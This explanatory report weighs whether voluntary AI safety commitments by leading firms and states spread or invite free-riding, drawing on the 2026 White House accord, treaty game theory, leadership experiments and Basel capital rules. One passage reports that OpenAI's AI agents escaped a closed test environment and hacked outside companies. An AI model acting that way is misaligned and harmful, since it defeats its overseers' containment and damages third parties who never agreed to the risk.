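# Staged Voluntary Adoption of AI Safety Commitments by Leading States and Firms

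## What is staged voluntary adoption, and why is it proposed for frontier AI?

Staged voluntary adoption is an arrangement in which some states or companies take on an obligation before others do, in the hope that the rest will follow. A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on safety controls for AI, which President Donald Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". Six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed it on September 29, 2026. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch with the signatories, but their companies did not sign, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The accord has no penalties or timeline. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted it, described it as a start that the whole industry could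 join.

Will an arrangement like this raise the general standard over time, as outsiders join and signers build on their commitments? Or can companies that stay out benefit indefinitely from any safety the signers produce, without sharing the burden?

Governments faced this question long before AI. Bank supervisors wrote common capital rules that each country then had to put into its own law, and the European Union's treaties began to let a group of member states go ahead with a common measure without the others. Staging appeals to negotiators because it lets willing actors begin without waiting for unwilling ones. In frontier AI the wait could be long, because no world regulator exists. On the day of the tech firms' self-policing accord, Trump also promised that the US government would not limit AI development, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI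 development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

### The developers and the people who check them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its research arm, Google DeepMind), Meta, and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Nvidia mainly supplies the chips the others use for training. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, invest in developers and train their own models.

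DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the leading Chinese developers. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and officials fear these models are catching up and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. All six signers of the accord are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*), so a large part of the field would have remained outside it even if Microsoft and Amazon had signed.

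Most big American developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The developer names the abilities it regards as dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests new models against these thresholds during training and before release. If a model crosses one, the developer has to add the matching safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's parameters or filters on what users can ask, before it goes further. The weakness is that the company that writes the framework also runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can rewrite the document.

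Outside evaluators are people or bodies independent of the developer who examine its models or its conduct. Some test models directly, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, does under voluntary agreements with companies. Others work more like financial auditors. Under the White House accord, each signer is to bring in an independent external auditor to judge whether its internal controls work. If a tester discovers that a model can break into a hospital's network, for example, an auditor can check whether the company then did what its own policy required. A voluntary agreement does not by itself give testers or auditors the power to stop a release.

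### By member, by date, by condition

In staging by member, some actors join first and others sign the same text later. Fifteen American companies gave President Joe Biden voluntary AI safety commitments in 2023, and the White House (2024) announced in July 2024 that Apple had signed them too. CAISI's testing agreements grew the same way, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signing after OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*.

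In staging by date, usually called a phase-in, everyone accepts the obligation at once, but it takes full effect in steps. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors from the major economies, agreed to make banks fund themselves with more capital (owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything) and to raise the requirement over several years. The risk is that participants will repeatedly ask for more time.

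Staging by condition relies on conditional commitments, which are promises of the form "I will if you will". In a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the signers called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, a joint arrangement on the speed of AI development that third parties could verify. No laboratory would have to slow down until its rivals had agreed to, and each could find out whether the others were keeping their word. The signers proposed the framework in addition to state, federal and international action, and said they were appealing to the companies directly because events were moving so quickly.

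Politicians often state the same condition in the negative. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Trump's remarks three weeks later suggest that this was not an offer to pause if China did. He told reporters that he had not wanted to do anything with China on AI because the United States was leading, as Rugaber and colleagues report. An actor that thinks it is winning may refuse a mutual pause even when the other side would keep its word.

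Real regimes usually combine these forms. The Basel rules came with a timetable, but each country had to write them into national law, which some did sooner than others. In a comment reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, suggested that an agreement to slow AI could begin with the United States and China and then add the countries those two would influence. That plan would combine a conditional deal between two powers with staging by member for everyone else.

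The word "voluntary" also has several senses, and people often conflate them when arguing about voluntary regimes. An obligation may be voluntary because an actor is free to join, because a member is free to leave, or because nobody enforces it. It can be voluntary in one sense but not another. A state chooses whether to ratify a treaty, but after that the treaty binds it, and leaving may take years of notice. A bank has no choice about capital rules once its home country has adopted them, even though the country chose to do so. The White House accord is voluntary in all three senses; Trump called it "morally binding". Each sense creates a different weakness. If actors are free to join, some may stay out. If members are free to leave, early adopters can withdraw when the obligation becomes burdensome. Without enforcement, a signature may change nothing in what a company does.

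### Why caution costs the cautious

A collective action problem arises when everyone in a group would be better off if all of them acted, but each member does better by leaving it to the others. Overfishing of a shared stock is the textbook example. Frontier AI development is at least partly a problem of this kind. Suppose one developer delays a model for three months to test whether it helps people build weapons. The developer loses customers, revenue and perhaps its best researchers, while any gain in safety goes to the whole world, including its rivals. The gain may also be small, because the risk of a catastrophe depends on what all developers do, and an attacker turned away by one company can try another's model.

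Damage from carelessness spreads the same way. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Neither had any say in OpenAI's precautions.

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools the world would need to deliberately set the pace of AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown now.

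The signers know the pressure at first hand, and many of them are senior, but they are a small and uneven sample. According to a count from the day of publication, reprinted by thezvi and based on LinkedIn staff totals, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. xAI was conspicuously absent. The argument also suits the companies, since it excuses each of them from going first. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that wanted a rule to bind both itself and its rivals would have had reason to support those proposals, although it might still have disliked the details.

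The textbook version of the problem also applies only in part, because some caution benefits the company that exercises it. OpenAI paused part of its model development after the Hugging Face breach, although no agreement required it to, and thezvi argues that the laboratories would serve their own interests by spending more on safety. To the extent that this is right, a pioneer gives up less than it fears. An arrangement among several actors is needed only for the caution that no company would choose in its own interest.

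Competition law is an obstacle to the most direct solution, because an agreement between rival companies to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of US antitrust scrutiny may deter joint work on safety even when the benefit is demonstrable. A company that adopts a policy on its own and invites others to copy it faces much less antitrust risk, which probably helps explain why so much AI safety policy has begun with single companies.

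In staged adoption, a pioneer is a state or firm that takes on an obligation before its peers do. A laggard stays out, joins late or applies the obligation weakly. Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. A ratchet is a process in which standards rise in steps and do not fall back. Laggards are not always free-riders. Microsoft has agreed to let CAISI test its models but has not signed the White House accord, and a company outside an agreement may have controls as good as those of the companies inside it.

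### Two expectations, and how to tell them apart

Those who favour starting with a few adopters expect others to follow. A developer that submits its models to outside testing and still sells them has shown that the testing is affordable. Its engineers work out methods that others can copy at lower cost. Customers, investors and journalists gain a standard for judging companies, and a company that refuses to be judged by it will have to explain why. Legislators, who seldom like to write technical rules from scratch, can make a practice that already works binding on the laggards too, a possibility the accord mentions. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, the signer best known for wanting a slower race, called the accord only "a start".

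The opposing view is that the same pioneer will have lost ground a year later. Its rivals have moved ahead while it spent months on testing, and customers and investors have followed them. Its careful practices now cover a smaller share of the frontier, so the world is little safer, and its own managers begin to question the policy. They loosen it, which gives other developers one less reason to be strict. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wrote that competitive pressure by default rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk. Anthropic, itself a pioneer, has argued that the developers with the weakest protections end up setting the pace.

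Each account may be right about a different obligation. Outside testing is a fairly small burden, and CAISI's agreements expanded from two of the large American developers to at least five. Slowing down is a large burden, and the signers say that nobody can do it first. But even the spread of testing is poor evidence that early adopters lead others to follow. The Center for AI Safety notes that the White House was considering an executive order on oversight of frontier models at about the time of the newer agreements, so the later companies may have been responding more to the government than to the example of OpenAI and Anthropic.

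Whether outsiders joined and whether the standard rose both help show which of the two expectations fits a particular regime. On the first test, who joined matters more than how many. Apple's signing of the Biden commitments added one company to the list, but a leading Chinese developer's signing would have changed far more about who was bound at the frontier. The second test requires comparing an agreement's original wording with its wording some years later, because an agreement can attract members precisely because its text is weak.

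Whether the standard was applied is the hardest question to answer from outside, so audits and published test results are especially useful here. Rugaber and colleagues observe that the companies already take some of the measures in the White House accord, or had promised them before, so full compliance might change very little. The time to check whether the pioneers held to the standard is when a rival has just released something better, because keeping a commitment shows little until there is a reason to break it.

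A regime must pass the second and fourth tests to qualify as a ratchet, while free-riding shows up in the first and third. The results take years to appear. The White House accord was barely two months old at the start of December 2026, whereas the first Basel capital agreement dates from 1988, and its successors have had time to succeed or fail on all four tests.

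## When do followers join a first mover, and when do they free-ride?

Economists and political scientists have studied this question mostly through pollution treaties, because no authority can force a country to sign one. A small example with ten actors, each a state or a company, reproduces much of what they found. An actor can adopt a safeguard at a cost of 3.75, and each adoption gives every actor a benefit of 1. An actor that adopts alone pays 3.75 and gets 1 back, so nobody starts. If all ten adopted, each would get 10 and pay 3.75, for a net gain of 6.25.

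Even if nine of the ten actors joined, the tenth would get 9 by staying out and 6.25 by joining. Joining leaves an actor 2.75 worse off however many others have joined, so the pioneers' example does not change the decision of an actor that considers only its own payoff.

In the second version, adopters also gain a benefit they can withhold from outsiders, worth 0.5 to each adopter for every other adopter. For example, companies that share reports of attacks on their systems learn more as more companies join. The table compares the two versions for an actor deciding whether to join.

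| Others who have adopted | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining, shared benefit only | Payoff from joining, with the members' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.75 | −2.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 6.25 | 10.75 |

With the members' gain, staying out still gives a slightly higher payoff when five others are in (5 against 4.75). Joining is better when six are in, and its advantage grows with every further member. Seven is therefore the smallest group that holds together, and once it forms, the other three will want to join too. A group of five unravels, even though all five are better off in it than with no agreement. Each member gets 3.25 but could get 4 by leaving. After one leaves, the remaining four would each gain even more by leaving, and so on until the last member is alone with a loss.

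The threshold between five and six other adopters is a tipping point. The ten actors can settle only where nobody adopts or everybody does, so what a pioneer achieves depends on whether enough others move with it to cross the threshold. A minimum participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only when a set number have joined, removes the risk of moving early. If the clause requires seven, an actor can sign safely, because it has no obligations until six others have signed and is better off as a member after that. The clause only has to bring in the first seven, since the other three then gain by joining. A sponsor such as a government could instead cover the losses of the first six joiners, which are 2.75 for the first, 2.25 for the second and so on down to 0.25 for the sixth. That would cost it 9, against a combined gain of 107.5 once all ten had adopted.

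### Why self-enforcing treaties stay small

Without the members' gain, the clause alone would have to keep the group together permanently. Suppose the ten agree that nobody adopts unless everybody does. If one refuses, the other nine would still gain 5.25 each by waiving the clause and adopting, so the holdout can wait for them to do that and collect 9. A threat to abandon the agreement is believable only if the remaining members would lose by carrying on. Here they would lose only if fewer than four were left, since three adopters would each put in 3.75 and get back 3.

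A group of four is therefore stable. Each member gets 0.25, and would get nothing if it left and the others stopped. A fifth actor has no reason to join, because the four will adopt without it. The six outsiders get 4 each, so the ten actors together get 25, or 40 percent of the possible 62.5. With a hundred actors, the stable group would still be four, and the total would be only 4 percent of the possible gain.

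Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion about treaties that no third party can enforce. Barrett used two models. In one, countries settle the number of signatories and the terms of the treaty together, and outsiders respond. In the other, countries meet repeatedly and can punish a defector, but only with punishments they would not prefer to call off. This limit on punishments is demanding. If one of the ten actors dropped the safeguard, the other nine could retaliate by dropping theirs, but each would lose 5.25 by doing so and would be tempted to forgive. In both models, treaties improve little on the outcome without cooperation when many countries share the resource. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, describes this finding as typical of the literature's standard model under a large set of assumptions about costs and damages.

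Hoel's paper *International Environment Conventions* finds that when a treaty requires every member to cut emissions by the same percentage, fewer countries take part as the required cut gets stricter. Even with the best possible percentage, total emissions in its numerical example were 45 percent higher than they would be if the countries maximised their joint welfare.

An earlier paper, Hoel's *Global environmental problems* (1991), is more discouraging for pioneers. Hoel studied a country that cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. If the countries never negotiate, the others cut less in response, because an extra tonne does less damage when the total is lower. Total emissions still fall, but by less than the pioneer's own cut. If the countries negotiate afterwards, the pioneer has weakened its position. In the ten-actor example, a full agreement would give each of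 the other nine a gain of 6.25. Once the pioneer has adopted for good, each of them already has 1, so a full agreement is worth only 5.25 more to them, and the pioneer can no longer offer its adoption in exchange for theirs. In Hoel's model, going first can weaken the agreement so much that total emissions end up higher than if nobody had done so. Hoel doubted that it was sensible for an environmental group to press its own government for unilateral cuts.

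The laboratory evidence on this is modest. *Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (2004) reports an experiment in which all participants chose their emission cuts at the same time. Cuts and profits changed in the direction Hoel predicted, though the changes were not always statistically significant. The experiment tests the partial offset, but not whether going first spoils a later negotiation.

Hoel also assumed that everyone knows how bad the damage is. Brandt (2013) dropped that assumption. A country that makes a costly cut may reveal that it has learned the damage is worse than other countries thought. If they believe it, they cut more and total emissions fall. The same could apply to AI safety, because developers see their own test results before anyone else. A company that held back a product after alarming tests would give its rivals information as well as a head start. The delay has to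 be costly to be a credible signal, since a company that would have delayed anyway for commercial reasons reveals nothing about danger by doing so.

### Starting with the keenest members

If large groups dilute an agreement, its founders could begin with the most willing and let others in later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued for this sequence in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, and predicted that organisations that start small will end up with deeper cooperation than those that start with many members.

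Their reasoning can be illustrated with eleven states that each prefer a different limit on pollution, from 1 for the strictest state to 11 for the laxest. All members must accept the same limit, which they choose by simple majority vote. If all eleven join at once, the middle state's preference wins and the limit is 6. If only the strictest five join, the limit is 3.

Voting rules can then preserve what the founders achieved. Suppose that the founders have set a limit of 4 and that changing it takes a two-thirds majority, as Downs and colleagues assumed. Even after all eleven have joined, only seven members want a looser limit, one short of the eight needed. The order of entry alone has kept the limit stricter than the 6 that a majority of all eleven would have chosen at the start.

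*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements* (Gilligan 2004) pointed out how much this trade-off depends on a single common limit. A common limit could also let the strictest founders, states 1 and 2, pollute more than before and still comply. Many treaties set a different obligation for each member, and Gilligan modeled five states bargaining over emissions in this way. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 each and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the four cleaner states lowers the total to 3.47, with the fifth still at 2. A treaty that includes the fifth lowers it to 2.18. The fifth cuts its emissions by only a third, to 1.34, but three of the others accept limits of 0.11 instead of 0.33 because they benefit from the fifth state's cut. The state that proposes the treaty relaxes its own limit slightly, from 0.47 to 0.51.

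On this account, founders lose nothing by letting a reluctant state in on easier terms, while keeping it out forgoes whatever it would have been willing to do. One weakness, which Gilligan acknowledges, is that the fifth state is better off outside, enjoying the others' cuts. It signs only because Gilligan assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts, which is seldom true of real treaties. Gilligan therefore explains how to include laggards without making the treaty shallower, but not how to get them to sign.

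Research on actual agreements offers mixed evidence of a trade-off between broad membership and depth, and the decision rule seems to matter a good deal. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, found that the world trade system became less effective at promoting trade as its membership grew, and blamed its consensus decision-making. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off affects the first agreement within a large group, whose members want different things, and expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation*, consider the idea too simple because depth has several dimensions, including how specific the obligations are, and an agreement may be demanding in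 one and lenient in another.

In the model of *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a coalition that starts small can also keep growing even though its members take only part of one another's interests into account. Loose, broad agreements in the model end sooner than tight, narrow ones but leave everyone better off. This contradicts the advice to begin with a strict core and suggests that a short-lived agreement has not necessarily failed.

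### Benefits that members can withhold

In the ten-actor example, outsiders joined because membership brought a benefit they could not get otherwise. Access to a large market can be such a benefit. In the 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the tendency of standards to rise towards those of large, strict jurisdictions. California set tougher rules for car exhausts than the rest of the United States, and carmakers had to meet them to sell there. A carmaker that had paid for the cleaner design had less reason to resist the same rule elsewhere, and might even welcome it because its competitors would have to pay too.

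Suppose one of the ten actors controls a market worth 3 to any other actor that meets its standard, and closes it to the rest. Each of the other nine then gets 1 from its own adoption plus 3 from market access, at a cost of 3.75, for a net gain of 0.25. This gain is the same however many others have adopted, so no minimum number of adopters is needed. The first mover also gains, because it pays 3.75 and receives a benefit of 10 once all ten have adopted.

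Evidence on how far the California effect reaches is mixed. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an essay introducing a volume that grew out of Vogel's work, notes that virtually all scholars who have examined the popular idea of a regulatory "race to the bottom" dispute it. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders* examined car emission standards in many countries and found a pattern consistent with trading up, in which developing countries' car exports to countries with stricter standards play a part. But *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined what US states spent on reducing pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California.

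A state can check a car's exhaust before the car goes on sale, so it can make access to its market depend on compliance. It has far less control over how a factory in another state treats its waste. The California effect should therefore be stronger for rules about products than for rules about how companies make them. Many AI safety obligations concern what happens inside the developer, such as how it tests a model or guards its parameters, and a customer cannot inspect these by using the finished service. A large buyer could still require an auditor's report before buying.

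Kölliker (2001), in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union*, generalised the point to cooperation among some members of the European Union. The theory is that how strongly a smaller group attracts initially unwilling members depends on the kind of good it produces. If the participants can keep the benefits to themselves, reluctant states eventually join to get them. If the good is open to all, outsiders benefit without joining and stay out. Kölliker discussed evidence from four policy areas. *Ever looser union* (2011) calls this the most elaborate theoretical framework for differentiated integration so far, though there have been few others. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig, in *Differentiated Integration in the European Union*, found that theories of its causes and effects were rare and that empirical work had concentrated on a few prominent cases, such as the single currency and the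 Schengen area of open borders.

Pioneers can sometimes create an excludable benefit where none exists. In the ten-actor example, free-riding is worth 2.75, so a penalty of 3 on every actor that stayed out would be enough to deter it. Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, and considered trade restrictions as the means. But Barrett worried that restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. Cutting off trade hurts the countries that do it, so an outsider may doubt that they will follow through. Barrett preferred to break the problem up into separate but linked agreements for individual gases.

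Restraint can also reward those who stay out. When one country taxes its steel mills, some production may move abroad, along with its emissions, which economists call leakage. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) splits a country's response to cuts elsewhere into three parts: free-riding on the improvement, leakage, and the effect of income changes on its demand for clean air. The last can offset the other two, so other countries' emissions need not rise.

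Leakage matters for the ten actors because it grows with the number of pioneers. Suppose that each adoption diverts 0.3 in business to every outsider. With nine others in, the last outsider would lose 2.7 by joining. The members' gain of 4.5 is then less than that loss plus the basic 2.75, and joining leaves an actor worse off however many others have joined. Models of an AI race usually make a similar assumption, that a developer that slows down loses ground to its rivals.

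### Do followers match a leader in the laboratory?

In all of these models except Brandt's, pioneers cannot influence others by example alone, because the actors care only about their own payoffs. Experiments with people test that assumption. In the standard game, each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. In a typical group of four, each token in the pool returns 0.4 to every member, so a contributor loses 0.6 per token while the group as a whole receives 1.6. In the version with a leader, the experimenters pick one member at random to contribute first, and the others see the amount before they choose. Selfish followers would still give nothing, and so would a selfish leader who expected that.

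Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, pooled individual decisions from 14 such experiments. Eleven of them, with 369 groups, also ran the game without a leader. Members contributed an average of 37.9 percent of their tokens without a leader and 50.7 percent with one. In like-for-like comparisons within the eleven experiments, the gain was 11 to 13 percentage points. Contributions declined over the rounds in both versions, as they usually do in these games, but leaders did not cut back faster than followers.

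Leaders gave 59.6 percent of their tokens and followers gave 47.8 percent, about four fifths as much. A separate meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), put the figure at 79 percent. Followers gave about 0.7 more tokens for each extra token their leader gave. That estimate is less secure than the effect of having a leader because, although the experimenters assigned the role of leader at random, leaders chose how much to give and could adjust it to what followers had done in earlier rounds.

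Leading can pay off even if followers only partly match the leader's contribution. A leader in a group of four who adds 10 tokens loses 6 directly. If the three followers then add 7 each, the 21 extra tokens return 8.4 to the leader, who ends up 2.4 ahead. Similarly, in the ten-actor example, a pioneer comes out ahead if its adoption leads three of the other nine to adopt. This fits Eichenseer's finding that leaders earn less than their followers but usually no less than an average player in a group without a leader. Even so, few people volunteer to lead.

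The effect of having a leader varies widely between experiments. In one experiment with 80 groups of three, contributions rose from 24 percent to 50 percent with a leader, but in three of the eleven experiments, groups with leaders gave less than groups without. The effect also shrinks as groups grow. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply a gain of about 17 percentage points in groups of three and almost none in groups of six, although they warn that few experiments varied group size and that larger groups often played for lower returns. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so it is closer in size to the groups in these experiments than a treaty among nearly 200 states would be.

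Gächter and Renner (2018) found that a leader's early contributions shape what followers expect of one another, and that the leader can do little to correct those expectations later, so a weak start is hard to repair. Gürerk and colleagues (2018) found that giving leaders the power to either reward or punish members raised contributions more than leading by example did. Leaders who had that power gained nothing further by also contributing first.

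These participants were mostly students at European universities, playing for small sums. They did not compete for customers or answer to shareholders or voters. The experiments are good evidence that many people will pay something to match a visible contribution, but weaker evidence that a company will do so when holding back would win it business.

### When each prediction holds

For an actor that looks only at its own payoff, the decision to join comes down to one sum:

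1 − 3.75 + *p* + (*m* − *d*) × *k*

Here *k* is the number of others that have already joined, and *p* is a fixed reward for joining, such as market access or an avoided penalty. *m* is the gain to a new member from each existing member, and *d* is the business an outsider gains from each member's restraint. The actor joins if the sum is above zero.

When *p*, *m* and *d* are all zero, Barrett's pessimism is justified, and a stable group covers a smaller share of the problem as the number of actors grows. Hoel's warning applies when others value further restraint less after the pioneer has acted, or when the main bargain has yet to be negotiated. The warning is weaker if others learn from the pioneer's step that the danger is greater than they believed.

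If *m* is larger than *d* by a wide enough margin, followers join after a tipping point, and the pioneers need enough partners or a participation clause to reach it. If *p* is above 2.75, followers join one at a time, whether or not others have joined. This is the case Vogel describes, and it requires a market too valuable to give up and a rule whose breach the market's owner can detect. If *d* is larger than *m*, each new adopter makes staying out more attractive, and only a penalty or a law that binds everyone will bring in the rest.

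Starting with a small, strict group makes sense when all members must meet the same standard and newcomers cannot easily loosen it. If obligations can differ, founders do better to include every actor that will accept some limit, unless that actor would gain more by refusing. Leading by example alone is most likely to work in small groups whose members can see what the others do, would rather match others than exploit them, and would win little business by not following.

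## Did phased bank capital rules raise standards worldwide?

Bank capital rules tested the same forces earlier. Two countries whose markets no international bank could ignore went first, and banks have warned ever since that business will leave any country with stricter rules than its neighbours.

A bank's capital is its owners' money, which comes mainly from selling shares and keeping past profits. A bank with $8 of capital behind $100 of loans can lose $8 before its depositors or taxpayers lose anything.

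Capital is also the expensive part of a bank's funding. Suppose shareholders expect 10 percent a year and depositors accept 4 percent. A bank that funds loans of 100 with 4 of capital and the rest in deposits pays 4.24 a year, while a bank with 8 of capital pays 4.48. The safer bank has to charge borrowers 0.24 points more or earn less, and a large company can borrow from a cheaper bank in another country. The cost difference is probably smaller in practice, since shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return, but economists disagree about how much smaller.

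### From two countries to more than a hundred

In the early 1980s Latin American governments struggled to repay loans from Western banks. The US Congress agreed to put more money into the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtors, and in return demanded that American banks hold more capital. The banks protested that they were already losing business to foreign rivals, particularly Japanese ones. Congress therefore tied the higher requirements to an international agreement, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

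The Basel Committee's members were slow to agree, so the American and British authorities made their own deal. On January 8, 1987, after three months of talks, they published a common way of measuring whether a bank had enough capital. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) attributed the move to growing demands from international banks for supervisors to align their rules. The Bank of England's accompanying *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) aimed to bring together policy in all countries with major banking centres.

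Political scientists commonly see an implied threat in the deal. An international bank needed to operate in New York and London, and supervisors there could refuse to let a thinly capitalised foreign bank open or expand. Japan reached an agreement with the United States and Britain later that year. In July 1988 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, the leading industrial economies of the time, approved the first Basel accord.

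The accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, with safer assets counted at less than their full value. An ordinary company loan of 100 counted as 100 and needed 8 of capital, while a home mortgage of 100 counted as 50 and needed 4. The negotiators made concessions to win over reluctant members. Japanese banks, for instance, could count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards part of the requirement, so their capital shrank when the stock market fell.

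The Basel Committee has no legal authority over any country, yet virtually all countries with internationally active banks introduced the accord, according to the Committee's own history. Cato puts the number at more than 100. Countries had a reason to join because foreign supervisors were more likely to admit banks whose home countries applied the accord. Lenders and credit rating agencies also used the capital ratio to compare banks, so a country that ignored it could raise its banks' borrowing costs.

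The accord also seems to have led banks to hold more capital. The average capital ratio of large Group of Ten banks rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996, according to a 1999 working paper from the Committee. The accord does not account for the whole increase, because the United States tightened its own law in the same period after a wave of bank failures. Banks also learned to move risks into forms that the risk weights undercounted.

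The second accord, Basel II, came in 2004 and let large banks use their own models to estimate many risk weights. This made the rules more precise on paper and allowed many banks to report lower requirements. The Committee concluded that the banking sector had entered the 2008 crisis with too much debt. By then, the number of participating countries had grown steadily, while the standard had risen and then slipped.

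### The Basel III timetable

In September 2010, two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Committee's governing body agreed to much higher requirements. Under the old rules, a bank could hold as little as 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets in common equity, the strongest kind of capital, which consists of ordinary shares and retained profits. Basel III set a minimum of 4.5 percent and added a buffer of 2.5 percent. A bank may draw on the buffer, but it faces limits on dividends and bonuses while it does so.

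| From January 1 | Minimum common equity (%) | Buffer (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 2014 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 2015 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2016 | 4.5 | 0.625 | 5.125 |
| 2017 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 5.75 |
| 2018 | 4.5 | 1.875 | 6.375 |
| 2019 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |

The United States and the EU both missed the first deadline and started in January 2014, but they reached the full 7 percent in 2019. Large international banks moved faster than the timetable. Their common equity, measured by the final definition, averaged about 7 percent in mid-2011 and more than 12 percent by 2019. Investors started judging banks by the 2019 requirement as soon as they knew it, so a bank that used all the time available looked weak.

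### Peer review and mock compliance

From 2012, supervisors from other countries examined how each member had written Basel III into its rules and graded the result on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. In December 2014 they rated the United States largely compliant, the second-highest grade, and the EU materially non-compliant, the second-lowest.

Two of the main problems in the EU were an exemption for derivatives contracts with ordinary companies, pension funds and governments, and lighter treatment of loans to small businesses. Banks normally need capital against the risk that a derivatives customer's credit will worsen, but the exemption removed that requirement for these contracts. The EU kept both provisions in the law it passed ten years later. The Committee could publish a bad grade but could not impose a penalty, and no other country shut out European banks. The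 reviews achieved more on smaller matters. According to the Committee, many jurisdictions made their rules more consistent with the Basel text during the reviews.

A country can also adopt the right rules and fail to apply them. The political scientist Andrew Walter called this "mock compliance" in *Governing Finance* (2008), a study of Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis. Compliance was weakest where it was costly for local businesses and hard for outsiders to observe. Rich countries did it too. Japan's Long-Term Credit Bank reported a capital ratio above the 8 percent minimum in March 1998, and the government nationalised it as insolvent that October. The ratio had looked healthy because the bank had not written down its bad loans.

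Even honest banks can calculate different capital ratios for the same loans. In 2013 the Committee asked 32 large banks to assess a common set of hypothetical loans with their own models. The choice of model alone could move the reported ratio of a bank with a true ratio of 10 percent by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction.

Some countries went above the minimum. Switzerland, which had rescued UBS in 2008, decided that UBS and Credit Suisse should hold total capital of about 19 percent of risk-weighted assets by 2019, including at least 10 percent in common equity. Both banks were very large compared with the Swiss economy, so the country had good reason to be strict whatever others did. The extra capital did not save Credit Suisse. It reported a common equity ratio of 14.1 percent at the end of 2022, but it collapsed the following March when customers withdrew their money,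 and UBS took it over.

The United States was also a pioneer in some respects. It set a higher capital surcharge for its largest banks than the Basel formula required and ran demanding annual stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. GlobalCapital's *Nationalist bank regulation from the US is the rule, not the exception* argues that these tests constrained the major American banks more than the Basel rules did.

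### The output floor and its postponements

The Committee completed Basel III in December 2017 with a second package, aimed mostly at banks' internal models. Its best-known element is the output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can lower its risk-weighted assets. Suppose the Committee's standard formula puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at 100, but the bank's models put them at 40. Without a floor, a 7 percent capital requirement means the bank needs 2.8 of capital. With a floor of 72.5 percent, the bank has to use 72.5 instead of 40 and needs about 5.1. The floor was to start at 50 percent in January 2022, rise by 5 points a year to 70 percent in 2026 and reach 72.5 percent in 2027.

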